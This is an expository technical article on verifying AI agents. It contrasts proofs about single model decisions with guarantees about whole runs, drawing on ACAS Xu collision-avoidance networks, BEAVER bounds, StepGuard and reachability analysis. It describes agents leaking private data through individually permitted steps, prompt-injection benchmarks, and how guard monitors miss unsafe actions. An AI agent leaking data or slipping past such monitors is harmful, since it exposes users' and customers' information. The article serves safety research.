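# Guarantees about single decisions and guarantees about outcomes for AI agents

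## A safe decision and a safe run are different claims

An AI agent is a system in which a model picks an action, software or machinery carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for its next choice. Consider an office assistant built on a language model. The company lets it send email and read confidential files on the company's drive, because it cannot summarise a contract without opening it. Someone asks the assistant to summarise customer feedback and share the summary with the team. It opens the customer records, writes a summary that includes customers' personal details, and emails it to a mailing list that includes an outside contractor. The company permits each of these steps, but together they send customers' personal details outside the company.

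The request comes from *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), which uses it to define safety drift, where a sequence of actions breaks a rule even though each action passes a check that judges it in its immediate context. This can happen without an attack. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent whose user books a clinic appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting but then sends the user's colleagues a notice that reveals what the appointment is for. Attackers can exploit the same weakness, and a survey, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), concludes that defenders have to protect the full trace of calls, arguments and results.

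Engineers met this problem earlier with neural networks that steer physical machines. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and much of the research on an early neural-network version of it concerns properties such as whether the network commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tested whether the aircraft stay apart. Their search usually found a near mid-air collision in less than a minute, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant responses to commands and an intruder that only flies straight. In one case, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network commands a turn that brings it back.

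A *single-decision guarantee* is a proven or measured property of one model output, for a stated set of inputs. An *outcome guarantee* is a proven or measured property of everything the agent does in its environment, from start to finish.

### The loop

The *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next. For the aircraft, this includes positions, headings and speeds; for the assistant, it includes the contents of files and mailboxes, who may open what, and what has already been sent. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the model. An *action* is the model's output, either a turn command or a tool call, which is a request to run a program with given arguments. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the model has received into an action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the textbook version, a function from states to actions with a neural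 network's weights as its parameters. An *environment model*, which control engineers call the plant model, describes which states can follow each state and action.

Each action changes the state on which the next decision rests. That arrangement is a *closed loop*, and it has the same shape for both machines:

| | State → | Observation → | Policy → | Action → | Next state, and round again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
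| Aircraft | positions, headings, speeds | seven numbers | neural network | one of five turn commands | positions one second later |
| Office assistant | files, mailboxes, permissions | text that the tools return | language model and the software around it | read a file, send an email | changed mailboxes, a longer transcript |

A *run* is the sequence of states, observations and actions from start to finish, $s_0, o_0, a_0, s_1, o_1, a_1, \ldots$ (some papers say trajectory or trace). For tool-using agents, *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes the model's side of the run as a growing list that starts with the original prompt and adds the output of each tool call. In that paper, a run is unsafe if the agent requests a forbidden program at any point.

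The assistant's policy includes both the language model and the harness, the software around it. As *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out, the model keeps no memory from one step to the next except what the harness feeds back to it. If an engineer changes how the harness filters the history, the policy changes even though the model stays the same. A claim about the agent's runs therefore has to specify both the model and the harness.

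A single-decision guarantee for a model $f$ has the form "for every input $x$ in a set $X$, $f(x)$ is an allowed output". The most common kind of outcome guarantee has the form "for every run that starts in an allowed state, no state $s_t$ along it is a bad one". Whoever writes the single-decision guarantee chooses $X$, but the loop produces the inputs in a run, and each one is partly a result of the model's own earlier actions. For example, someone can correctly answer yes to "May the assistant send email?" without considering what the assistant's transcript will contain by the time it sends.

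### Scope and strength

People use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different weight. It helps to ask about scope (one output, a bounded number of steps, or a run of any length) and separately about strength (a proof for all cases, a bound on a probability, or an estimate from tests). Here is what each combination would look like for the office assistant, with invented figures:

| | Proof for all cases | Bound on a probability | Estimate from tests |
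|---|---|---|---|
| One output | No possible reply to this prompt contains a customer's phone number | At most 1 reply in 1,000 to this prompt contains one | None of 500 sampled replies contained one |
| Bounded number of steps | No sequence of up to 20 tool calls sends confidential text outside | At most 1 run in 100, of up to 20 calls, does so | 2 of 300 trial runs did so |
| Run of any length | However long the assistant works, no confidential text goes outside | Rarely worth much | Out of reach |

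Published evidence about single decisions includes proofs, probability bounds and test results. The classic proofs concern ACAS Xu. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes how Katz and colleagues checked that prototype networks advise a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. A language model samples its reply, so the natural claim about it is a probability. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) takes one prompt and one fixed checking program and explores the possible replies, starting with the most likely. If replies with a total probability of 0.90 have passed the check so far and replies with a total probability of 0.03 have failed, the true probability that a reply passes is between 0.90 and 0.97, and further exploration can only narrow that range. For a guard model such as *StepGuard* (2026), the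 evidence comes from tests. The model receives the user's request, the history and one proposed action, and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe. Because it receives the history, such a guard might well catch the leaking email, but a score for its verdicts on single actions still measures only single decisions.

A proof about a bounded number of steps has to cover every possible sequence up to that limit. Doshi and colleagues did this for a model of their calendar agent in Alloy, a modelling language with an analyser that searches all sequences up to a chosen length. The analyser quickly found leaks when the model had no policies, and found none once policies were added. For neural controllers, this sort of analysis is an established field with a competition. Entrants in the 2026 round applied four tools to 12 benchmark problems, according to EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026).

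Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, compute an upper bound on the probability of harm within a fixed number of tool calls. They estimate from logs how the environment responds to each type of call and assume the worst about whatever the logs leave uncertain. On a small test grid, the bound for 16 steps was 7.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The exact worst case, which they could calculate for that grid, was 0.9 per cent.

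Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the violation rate by running an agent on 40 simulated tasks, several times each, for 357 runs in all. All 100 runs of the research and communication tasks ended in a violation, compared with 4 of 90 runs of the system administration tasks. The communication figure may be too high because the labels record which tools the agent called and how sensitive the files were, so an email that left out the sensitive parts still counts as a leak.

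Proof is the only strength of guarantee that is much use for runs of any length. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, divide the possible positions and headings of a taxiing aircraft into finitely many cells and compute which cells can follow which. Following those links until no new cells appear covers even a run that never ends. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove that a small agent framework blocks every forbidden effect, whatever sequence of actions the model emits. They assume the model can emit any permitted type of action (the unconstrained-agent assumption), so the proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained. It does depend on every effect on the world passing through the interface they checked, a condition called complete mediation.

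Tests can't show that a run of unlimited length is safe, because every test ends. Bounds on the probability of harm usually weaken as the run gets longer. If the chance of harm at each step never falls below some fixed amount above zero, harm is eventually certain. In the statistical model that Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted to their runs, harm is eventually certain from every starting point, so they report the risk within a few steps instead.

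Bak and Tran's comparison shows how much weaker tests can be than proof. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each, with the two aircraft starting at different heights and converging. The batches averaged 0.07 unsafe encounters, so at least 93 of them contained none. In every unsafe case found across the 150 million simulations, the system's own aircraft was flying at 343 feet per second or slower. Their systematic search found an unsafe case at 964 feet per second.

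### Soundness, over-approximation, invariants

A verification method is *sound* if every system it classifies as safe is safe. This guarantee covers only the system analysed. Bak and Tran's soundness theorem applies to a version of ACAS Xu that rounds its measurements to a grid before the network runs, and they warn that the safety of this version does not establish the safety of the original.

The reachable set is all the states the loop can be in at a given time. Tools that compute it often produce only an *over-approximation*, a set that is certain to contain the true set but may be larger. If the over-approximation contains no collision, neither does the true set, but a collision in the over-approximation may be a false alarm.

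An *invariant* is a condition that holds at the start and that every allowed step preserves, so it holds however long the run lasts. "No confidential text has left the company" is not an invariant under the office assistant's two permissions, because the assistant can break it by reading a file and then sending an email. *ToolGate* (2026) defines a safe run as one in which each tool call satisfies a contract about what holds before and after it, and a global invariant holds in every state.

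### Safety rules and completion rules

A *safety rule* requires that something bad never happens, and a *completion rule* requires that something good eventually happens. Computer scientists call completion rules liveness properties. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) defines both kinds the same way. A run breaks a safety rule at an identifiable moment, such as when an agent sends an email it was forbidden to send, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. A run has not broken a completion rule as long as the good thing might still happen.

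The taxiing aircraft has one requirement of each kind. It must never leave the runway, and it must end up heading for the centre. The calendar agent also has one of each. Its emails must not contain private information the user has not authorised, and it must tell the other attendees whenever it moves an event.

An agent that does nothing keeps every safety rule, so an outcome guarantee made up only of safety rules can be worthless to someone who wants the work done. Baheri and Wei give the example of a filter that permits only halting, which they call "safe and useless". Their experiments produced a similar result. The smallest language model they tested, at its most predictable setting, always began with a forbidden call. Their filter reduced the share of its episodes that ended in harm from 70.7 per cent to zero, but the model never completed the task with or without the filter.

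Safety can also conflict with completing the task. Doshi and colleagues consider a cautious policy that forbids email once the agent has listed the events in the calendar. This stops the leak, but the agent presumably has to list the events to notice a clash, and then it couldn't email anyone about the meeting it moved.

A deadline can turn a duty to act eventually into a safety rule. The same researchers tighten the duty to notify by requiring an email to every attendee directly after each update. A run now breaks the rule at a specific point, the next call that is not one of those emails, so the rule is technically a safety rule and a tool that checks only safety rules can handle it. This is convenient because users of an office assistant seldom mean "eventually" anyway.

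### Where a controller and a language agent differ

ACAS Xu takes in seven numbers and outputs one of five commands, and the idealised analysis describes the aircraft's motion with a few lines of textbook geometry. Baheri and Wei note that the natural state for a language agent's policy is the whole transcript, which includes every prompt, call and reply so far and has no length limit. They replace it with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. Their bound holds only if those facts, together with the action, capture everything in the transcript that affects what happens next. For the office assistant, the list would have to include whether it has read a confidential file.

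The environments differ too. A language agent acts on software and on people, and there is no equation for what a colleague does with an email. But this is a difference of degree. Farrell and colleagues list modelling unpredictable physical surroundings among the main difficulties for autonomous systems in general, and some controllers take in more than a handful of numbers. The taxiing aircraft steers by camera, and there is no established mathematical description of all the images a camera might deliver. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, following earlier work, therefore reduce the image to 8 by 16 grey pixels and replace the camera with a second neural network that generates the image from the aircraft's position and heading. Their proof applies to an aircraft with that artificial camera.

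Operators replace language models within months, and Baheri and Wei observe that a safety argument tied to one model is out of date almost as soon as it is written. This favours proofs that don't depend on the model, like Moon and Varshney's, but such proofs can only cover rules about actions, their arguments and recorded state. They can cover "no outside email after reading a confidential file" but not "no email that gives away what was in the file", because the second rule depends on what the email's words mean.

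## Proving a property of one decision, and what the proof leaves out

The ACAS Xu prototype uses feedforward networks, which pass input numbers through a series of layers to produce output numbers. The same input always gives the same output. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies a non-linear function to the result. In these networks that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

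To prove a property of a network like this, an engineer chooses a region of inputs, usually a range for each input, and states a condition on the output, such as "the score for a left turn stays below 10". The region contains far too many points to test one at a time, so the program that searches for the proof, called a verifier, calculates with whole ranges.

### Ranges, lines and cases

Suppose that each value $h_j$ in one layer lies between a lower limit $l_j$ and an upper limit $u_j$. Before it applies the ReLU, a neuron in the next layer computes $z = b + \sum_j w_j h_j$. This sum can't be larger than

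$$b + \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j u_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j l_j ,$$

which takes the upper limit wherever the weight is positive and the lower limit wherever it is negative. Swapping the limits gives the smallest possible sum. The verifier applies the ReLU to both numbers to get the neuron's own range, and carries on layer by layer until it reaches the output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use the same rule to tighten limits in the verifier they tried out on the ACAS Xu networks.

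The result is an over-approximation, and often a very loose one, because the calculation lets every neuron reach its extreme independently. The neurons all depend on the same inputs, so they may never reach their extremes together.

Linear bounds keep track of some of this dependence. For each neuron, the verifier stores straight-line expressions in the network's inputs that the neuron's value can't rise above or fall below. A weighted sum of straight lines is another straight line, so the only difficulty is the ReLU, whose graph has a corner at zero. If $z$ can lie on either side of zero, between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

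$$\max(0,z) \ge 0, \qquad \max(0,z) \ge z, \qquad \max(0,z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

The last expression is the line that joins the two ends of the graph. If $z$ can't change sign anywhere in the region, the ReLU is a straight line there and the bound is exact.

Sometimes the linear bounds are too loose to show whether the condition holds. The verifier then picks a neuron whose input $z$ could be positive or negative and splits the problem into two cases, $z \ge 0$ and $z \le 0$. In each case the neuron's ReLU is linear, so the verifier can represent it exactly, and the added constraint often narrows the ranges of other neurons too. If the condition holds in every case, it holds for the whole region.

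### Two neurons by hand

Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output $y$:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2 .$$

The region is $-2 \le x \le 2$ and the condition is $y \le 1.25$.

We first compute the range of each neuron. The first neuron lies between 0 and 2. The sum inside the second runs from $-3$ to 1, so that neuron lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most $2 - 2 \times 0 = 2$, which is too high to prove the property. But the output never reaches 2, because $h_1$ is 2 only at $x = 2$, where $h_2$ is 1, not 0.

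Linear bounds do better. For the first neuron $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so $h_1 \le (x+2)/2$. For the second, $h_2 \ge 0$ and $h_2 \ge x - 1$. Putting these into the formula for $y$ gives two upper limits:

$$y \le \frac{x+2}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad y \le \frac{x+2}{2} - 2(x-1) = 3 - 1.5x .$$

The first line rises with $x$ and the second falls. They cross at $x = 1$, where both equal 1.5, so $y$ can never exceed 1.5. This bound is closer, but still above 1.25.

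We now split on the first neuron. If $x \le 0$, then $h_1 = 0$. The sum inside the second neuron is at most $-1$, so $h_2 = 0$ and $y = 0$. If $x \ge 0$, then $h_1 = x$, and the two limits become $y \le x$ and $y \le 2 - x$. These cross at $x = 1$, where both equal 1. So $y \le 1$ over the whole region, which proves the condition. One split was enough for two neurons because the first case also fixes the second neuron's output at 0.

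If the condition had been $y \le 0.9$, no amount of splitting would have proved it, because the network outputs 1 at $x = 1$. A complete verifier would eventually return an input like this as a counterexample.

### What an exact answer costs

A network with $n$ ReLUs can require up to $2^n$ cases, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete by converting a standard hard logic problem into a question about a ReLU network. They therefore expect long searches in the worst case and try to delay splitting into cases for as long as possible. Their program searches for an input that violates the condition. It lets a neuron's input and output disagree temporarily, then repairs the disagreement, and splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. They often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons tightened the limits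 enough to determine which case applied to each of the others.

The commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three of eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours for each question. The program by Katz and colleagues answered all eight, taking no more than 93 seconds on any of them. Their method is sound in theory, but the program uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee soundness. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

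### One reply from a language model

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks each token at random from a probability distribution, and each pick affects the next distribution. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that verifiers for ordinary networks can't handle this combination. A single reply is already a small loop, but an unusually easy one to analyse, because only the text so far changes between tokens.

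A single-decision guarantee for a language model has to specify the exact weights, the prompt, how the software samples tokens, and a checker that accepts or rejects a finished reply. The guarantee is about the probability that the checker accepts. BEAVER, a verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues built, covers every reply the model might give to one prompt, up to a chosen cut-off. The guarantee for a ReLU network instead covers every input in a region, and each input has only one output.

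BEAVER stores partial replies in a tree. The probability of a partial reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and one run of the model on that partial reply gives the probability of every possible next token. The program repeatedly takes the most probable item that it has not yet dealt with. If the item is unfinished, it runs the model and adds the continuations to the tree; if it is finished, it calls the checker. At any moment,

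$$\text{(accepted so far)} \;\le\; P(\text{reply passes}) \;\le\; 1 - \text{(rejected so far)} ,$$

where both brackets stand for total probability.

Wadhwa and colleagues give a toy example in which a user asks for a command that lists all files, including hidden ones. The checker rejects any reply that contains `rm`, `chmod` or `/etc/passwd`. On its first run, the model assigns probability 0.60 to replies that start with `ls`, 0.15 to `echo`, 0.12 to `rm`, and small amounts to the rest. BEAVER follows the most likely branches and accepts `ls -la` (0.30), `ls` (0.18) and `echo ~` (0.10), which total 0.58. It rejects `rm -rf /home` (0.09). After eight runs of the model, no remaining branch has a probability above the 0.08 cut-off, and the true probability of a pass lies between 0.58 and 0.91. If the checker may reject a reply as soon as `rm` or `chmod` appears, the upper limit drops to 0.83.

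Two of the three accepted commands don't do what the user asked, since plain `ls` leaves out hidden files and `echo ~` only prints the path of the home directory. The bound is still correct, because it concerns only the checker's list of forbidden strings.

In the main experiments, Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. The checkers looked for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. The researchers called a prompt risky if the probability of a pass was below 0.9 and safe otherwise, so a "safe" prompt may still produce a bad reply up to one time in ten. For Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER showed that 155 of the 300 coding prompts were risky and 25 were safe, and left 120 undecided.

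Verdicts based on bounds of this kind are right as long as the checker is right, so they don't have an error rate in the usual sense. However, some prompts get no verdict. For code, that share was between 40 and 54 per cent, depending on the model. A rival method that draws random replies and adds up their probabilities is also sound, but it left more prompts undecided. On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the rival method, with fewer runs of the model.

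The method needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't apply it to a model they reach only through an API. The replies in these experiments were at most 32 tokens long, and the search grows quickly with length. A tool call that includes the body of an email can easily be longer. An agent's transcript also grows at every step, and a bound for one transcript doesn't carry over to the next. Wadhwa and colleagues can extend their result to a collection of prompts by sampling from it. They show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the adversarial prompts in their email-address collection are risky for every model. But someone has to choose that collection in advance, and an agent produces its own prompts as it works.

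Even within one reply, a safe first part is weak evidence that the second part is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning that two models write before they answer, then used BEAVER to bound the probability that the answer passes a security check. When the draft code in the reasoning passed the check, BEAVER still certified the answer as risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other.

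### Guard models and their mistakes

A guard model gives weaker evidence about each decision but works on transcripts as they arrive. The guard in *StepGuard* is a language model with 4 billion parameters. Its developers generated training examples in groups that share a history up to one risky moment and then diverge. In one version the agent does something harmful, and in others it refuses or finds a safe alternative. They also added harmless examples that use the same tools, so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat a particular tool as a warning sign.

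On two benchmarks of single tool calls, the guard's verdict was right 95.7 and 73.8 per cent of the time, an average of 84.8. For anyone who wants to use the guard, the split between false alarms and missed unsafe cases matters more than this average. In a comparison of training methods, the final version wrongly flagged 21.6 per cent of safe cases and missed 13.6 per cent of unsafe ones. The developers also hand-labelled 100 complete traces from a different agent. The guard wrongly flagged 12 of the 50 safe traces and missed 6 of the 50 unsafe ones.

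The developers then ran the guard inside a working agent. On AgentDojo, a test environment where attackers plant instructions in the data that the agent reads, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 25.1 to 1.2 per cent, a 95 per cent reduction. On AgentDyn, a similar environment, it fell from 21.2 to 9.3 per cent, a 56 per cent reduction. These figures measure runs, so they are evidence about outcomes. The reductions differed this much with the same guard and the same agent, which shows that accuracy on single calls is a poor predictor of the guard's effect.

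The guard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed on AgentDyn, from 73.3 to 66.7 per cent. On AgentHarm, where users ask for harmful things outright, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9 to 52.8 per cent. The tests don't include attackers who adapt to the guard, and *StepGuard* does not claim a formal guarantee.

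### The 45 collision-avoidance networks

Researchers have proved properties of single decisions and analyzed whole encounters for the same ACAS Xu neural networks. The designers of ACAS Xu calculated the best advisory for a vast number of situations in advance and stored the answers in a table. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) describes how engineers thinned this table from hundreds of gigabytes to 2 gigabytes, which may still be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained neural networks to imitate the table in a few megabytes. All the results below concern those networks, which are based on an early prototype's table and not on any system in service.

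There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Each has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3.

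Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third, known as φ₃, has become the standard example. It requires that when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. The exact region is a small box:

| Input | Range in φ₃ |
|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of intruder | within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead |
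| Relative heading of intruder | 3.10 radians or more, where π is exactly head-on |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

Katz and colleagues proved φ₃ for 42 of the 45 networks, using 52,080 splits and just under eight hours of computing. The definition of φ₃ excludes the other three networks, which apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from being at the same altitude, because a turn may not be needed yet.

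The program ran out of time on the seventh property, which covers almost the whole range of inputs for one network. It found that the eighth was false, and the counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the table that simulations had already shown.

φ₃ is a true statement about 42 networks, but a little arithmetic shows how little it can do for the aircraft. Two aircraft that approach head-on at these speeds close the gap by at least 1,900 feet every second, so they meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet. In level flight they will pass within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision, whatever the network advises. The proof guarantees a turn that comes too late to matter. Whether the aircraft stay apart depends on the advisories of the previous minute, and φ₃ doesn't cover those.

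### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. They assumed perfect sensors, instant responses, an intruder that flies straight, and constant speeds for both aircraft. The networks choose a new advisory every second, and the analysis checks for a collision at the same moments. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the range in which the system is active. A real system would have to cope with much worse conditions, but these assumptions make any failure more informative, because noise, delay or an erratic intruder can't have caused it.

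They avoided the difficulty of reasoning about the inside of a network by rounding its inputs. If positions, speeds and headings can take only the values on a grid, there are finitely many inputs, and the program can simply run the network on each one it needs. They also searched backwards, since the states that count as a collision are far fewer than the states from which an encounter can begin. The search takes each small group of collision states in turn:

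1. Assume an advisory for the last second, and compute exactly which states one second earlier would lead into the group under that advisory.
2. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the ones where they really do give that advisory.
3. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in this group. If one of them has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, the search has found a complete path from an allowed start to a collision.

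The first step can be exact because one second of flight at a fixed rate of turn is a linear transformation, which the program can invert. At the coarsest grid, Bak and Tran divided the collision states into 1,267,200 groups, one for each combination of 4 squares of position, 11 bands of own speed, 12 bands of intruder speed, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for altitude (level, or closing vertically).

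A path to a collision in the rounded system might not be one in the original, so they replayed each path on the original networks. If the aircraft did not collide, they refined the grid and tried again. They prove that this process must end, either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a real failure of the original. In practice, it found collisions in the original system almost immediately.

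In one case, a slow aircraft meets a fast intruder. The networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix that.

The second failure worried Bak and Tran more. The aircraft flies at 114 feet per second. The intruder starts about 61,500 feet away, behind and to the left, flying at 1,100 feet per second on a course that will cross behind the aircraft. If the aircraft kept flying straight, the two would pass more than 4,200 feet apart. For seven seconds the networks output "clear of conflict". Then, with the intruder still ten miles away, they output a weak right turn. Every later advisory is also a right turn, weak or strong. The aircraft turns almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and 61 seconds after the start the two are 254 feet apart.

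None of the ten properties covers any of these advisories. φ₃, for example, applies only to an aircraft flying at least 980 feet per second, and this one is flying at about an eighth of that speed. The mistake would also be hard to catch with a property of a single output, because a weak right turn from ten miles away is harmless by itself. It does damage here because 53 more right turns follow it.

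Another failure involves the intruder's direction, which the networks receive as an angle between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. As the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, the angle jumps from one end of this range to the other, and the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran suspect that the jump causes the collision that follows. Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input can alter the advisory, but such a test would miss this problem because the angle changes by almost the full input range when the intruder has barely moved.

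### Where a proof succeeded, and what simulation missed

Most of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the aircraft's own speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. This time the proof succeeded for the version with rounded inputs. It covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a large server. When they lowered the speed range to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the search again found a collision in the original system.

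The proof is an outcome guarantee, since it covers every encounter that satisfies its assumptions, but its use is narrow. It covers only speeds from about 680 to 820 miles per hour, and few unmanned aircraft fly that fast. An operator relying on it would also have to install the rounding step in front of the networks. Bak and Tran suggest that this step might appeal to certifiers, because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. The design would then behave much like the table that the networks replaced.

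The networks' original developers relied on simulations of 1.5 million random encounters, and Bak and Tran used batches of the same size in their random tests. For aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With changing altitude separation, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch, or about one in 21 million encounters.

The simulations also missed collisions with slower intruders. In level flight, they produced collisions only with intruders flying at 927 feet per second or faster, while the backward search found one with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second.

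Developers usually judge such systems by simulating many encounters and comparing the number of collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran note that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it, as in the case of the 54 right turns.

Sheikhi and Bak later relaxed one of the favourable assumptions by letting the intruder hold a constant turn. In random encounters in level flight, with varying speeds, distance and heading, the collision rate was roughly 50 to 75 times as high as with an intruder that flies straight. They proposed a series of increasingly difficult closed-loop test problems for verification tools, and judged that in 2023 the tools could not yet solve the hardest, which covers all of those variations at once.

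## Computing every state a neural controller can reach

Bak and Tran rounded the inputs to the ACAS Xu networks and ran the networks on millions of separate cases, so they didn't have to analyze the networks' internals. Most tools for verifying neural controllers instead work forwards with whole sets of states. They start with the set of every possible starting state, bound the network's output over that set, and compute a new set that contains every state the system can be in one step later. They repeat this for each step up to a horizon, the last step that the claim covers. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no run can reach one before the horizon.

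### The procedure and its two conditions

Let the state $x_t$ be a list of numbers, $\pi$ the network and $f$ the environment model, so that $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t))$. Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, define the true reachable sets step by step from a start set $X_0$:

$$R_0 = X_0, \qquad R_{t+1} = \{\, f(x, \pi(x)) : x \in R_t \,\}.$$

Computing these sets exactly is usually intractable. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation $\hat R_t$ of each one:

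1. Set $\hat R_0$ to the start set, or to a simple shape that contains it.
2. Bound the network's output over $\hat R_t$.
3. Combine those bounds with the environment model to get a set $\hat R_{t+1}$ that contains every possible next state. If the model's equations are non-linear, bound them too. If wind or sensor noise can disturb the system, allow for the largest disturbance in each direction.
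4. Check the new set against the unsafe states and the goal.
5. Return to step 2 until the horizon $N$.

With $A_t$ for the unsafe states at step $t$ and $G$ for the goal set, the avoid condition and the reach condition are

$$\hat R_t \cap A_t = \varnothing \ \text{ for every } t = 0, \ldots, N \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat R_N \subseteq G .$$

The avoid condition expresses a safety rule, and the reach condition expresses a rule that the task must be completed by a deadline. Because the computed sets are over-approximations, if either condition holds for them, it also holds for the true sets.

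*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a slightly weaker definition, under which every run must enter the goal set at some step before the horizon, though not necessarily the same step. But its check passes only if the whole computed set lies inside the goal at a single step. If the runs pass through a small goal one after another, the system meets the definition but fails the check, even when the computed sets are exact.

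If a computed set overlaps the unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may be a false alarm. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from that year's competition for closed-loop tools. One problem was to determine whether a neural controller keeps a double pendulum within certain limits for one second. The result from one tool, CORA, was inconclusive. Two others, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, proved that the controller does, after dividing the start set into 225 and 72 pieces, respectively.

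To show that a system is unsafe, a tool needs an actual run that breaks the rule. CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the rule, CORA recomputes that run with reachability analysis, because simulation alone is not sound.

### Two steps by hand

In a simple example, the state is a single number $x$ that starts somewhere in $[1, 2]$. At each step, the controller outputs $u = -0.5x$ and the state becomes $x' = x + u$. This controller is a linear function rather than a neural network, so the true reachable sets are easy to find. Each step halves $x$, so the sets are $[0.5, 1]$ after one step and $[0.25, 0.5]$ after two.

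We now bound the controller and the movement separately. If $x$ lies in $[1, 2]$, then $u$ lies in $[-1, -0.5]$. The smallest possible value of $x + u$ is $1 - 1 = 0$ and the largest is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, so the next set is $[0, 1.5]$. Over that set, $u$ lies in $[-0.75, 0]$, and the same calculation gives $[-0.75, 1.5]$ for the following step.

| Step | True set | Separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
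| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] |
| 3 | [0.125, 0.25] | [−1.5, 1.875] |

The true set halves in width at every step, while the computed one becomes one and a half times as wide. After ten steps the true set is less than 0.001 wide and the computed set about 58. If negative values of $x$ were unsafe, the analysis would become inconclusive at the second step, although $x$ never goes below zero.

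The calculation goes wrong because it treats $u$ as independent of $x$. The lower limit of 0 comes from combining $x = 1$ with $u = -1$, but the controller outputs $-1$ only when $x$ is 2. We can avoid this error by keeping $u$ as an expression in $x$ for as long as possible. Substituting that expression first gives $x' = x - 0.5x = 0.5x$, and then putting in the range of $x$ gives exactly $[0.5, 1]$.

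A real network has no such simple formula, but the linear bounds that verifiers compute for single decisions will do. Suppose a verifier shows that

$$-0.5x - 0.1 \;\le\; u \;\le\; -0.5x + 0.1$$

for every state that matters. Then $x'$ lies between $0.5x - 0.1$ and $0.5x + 0.1$, which gives $[0.4, 1.1]$ after one step and $[0.1, 0.65]$ after two. The sets are a little too large, but the excess stays small. However many steps follow, the computed set is never more than 0.4 wider than the true one.

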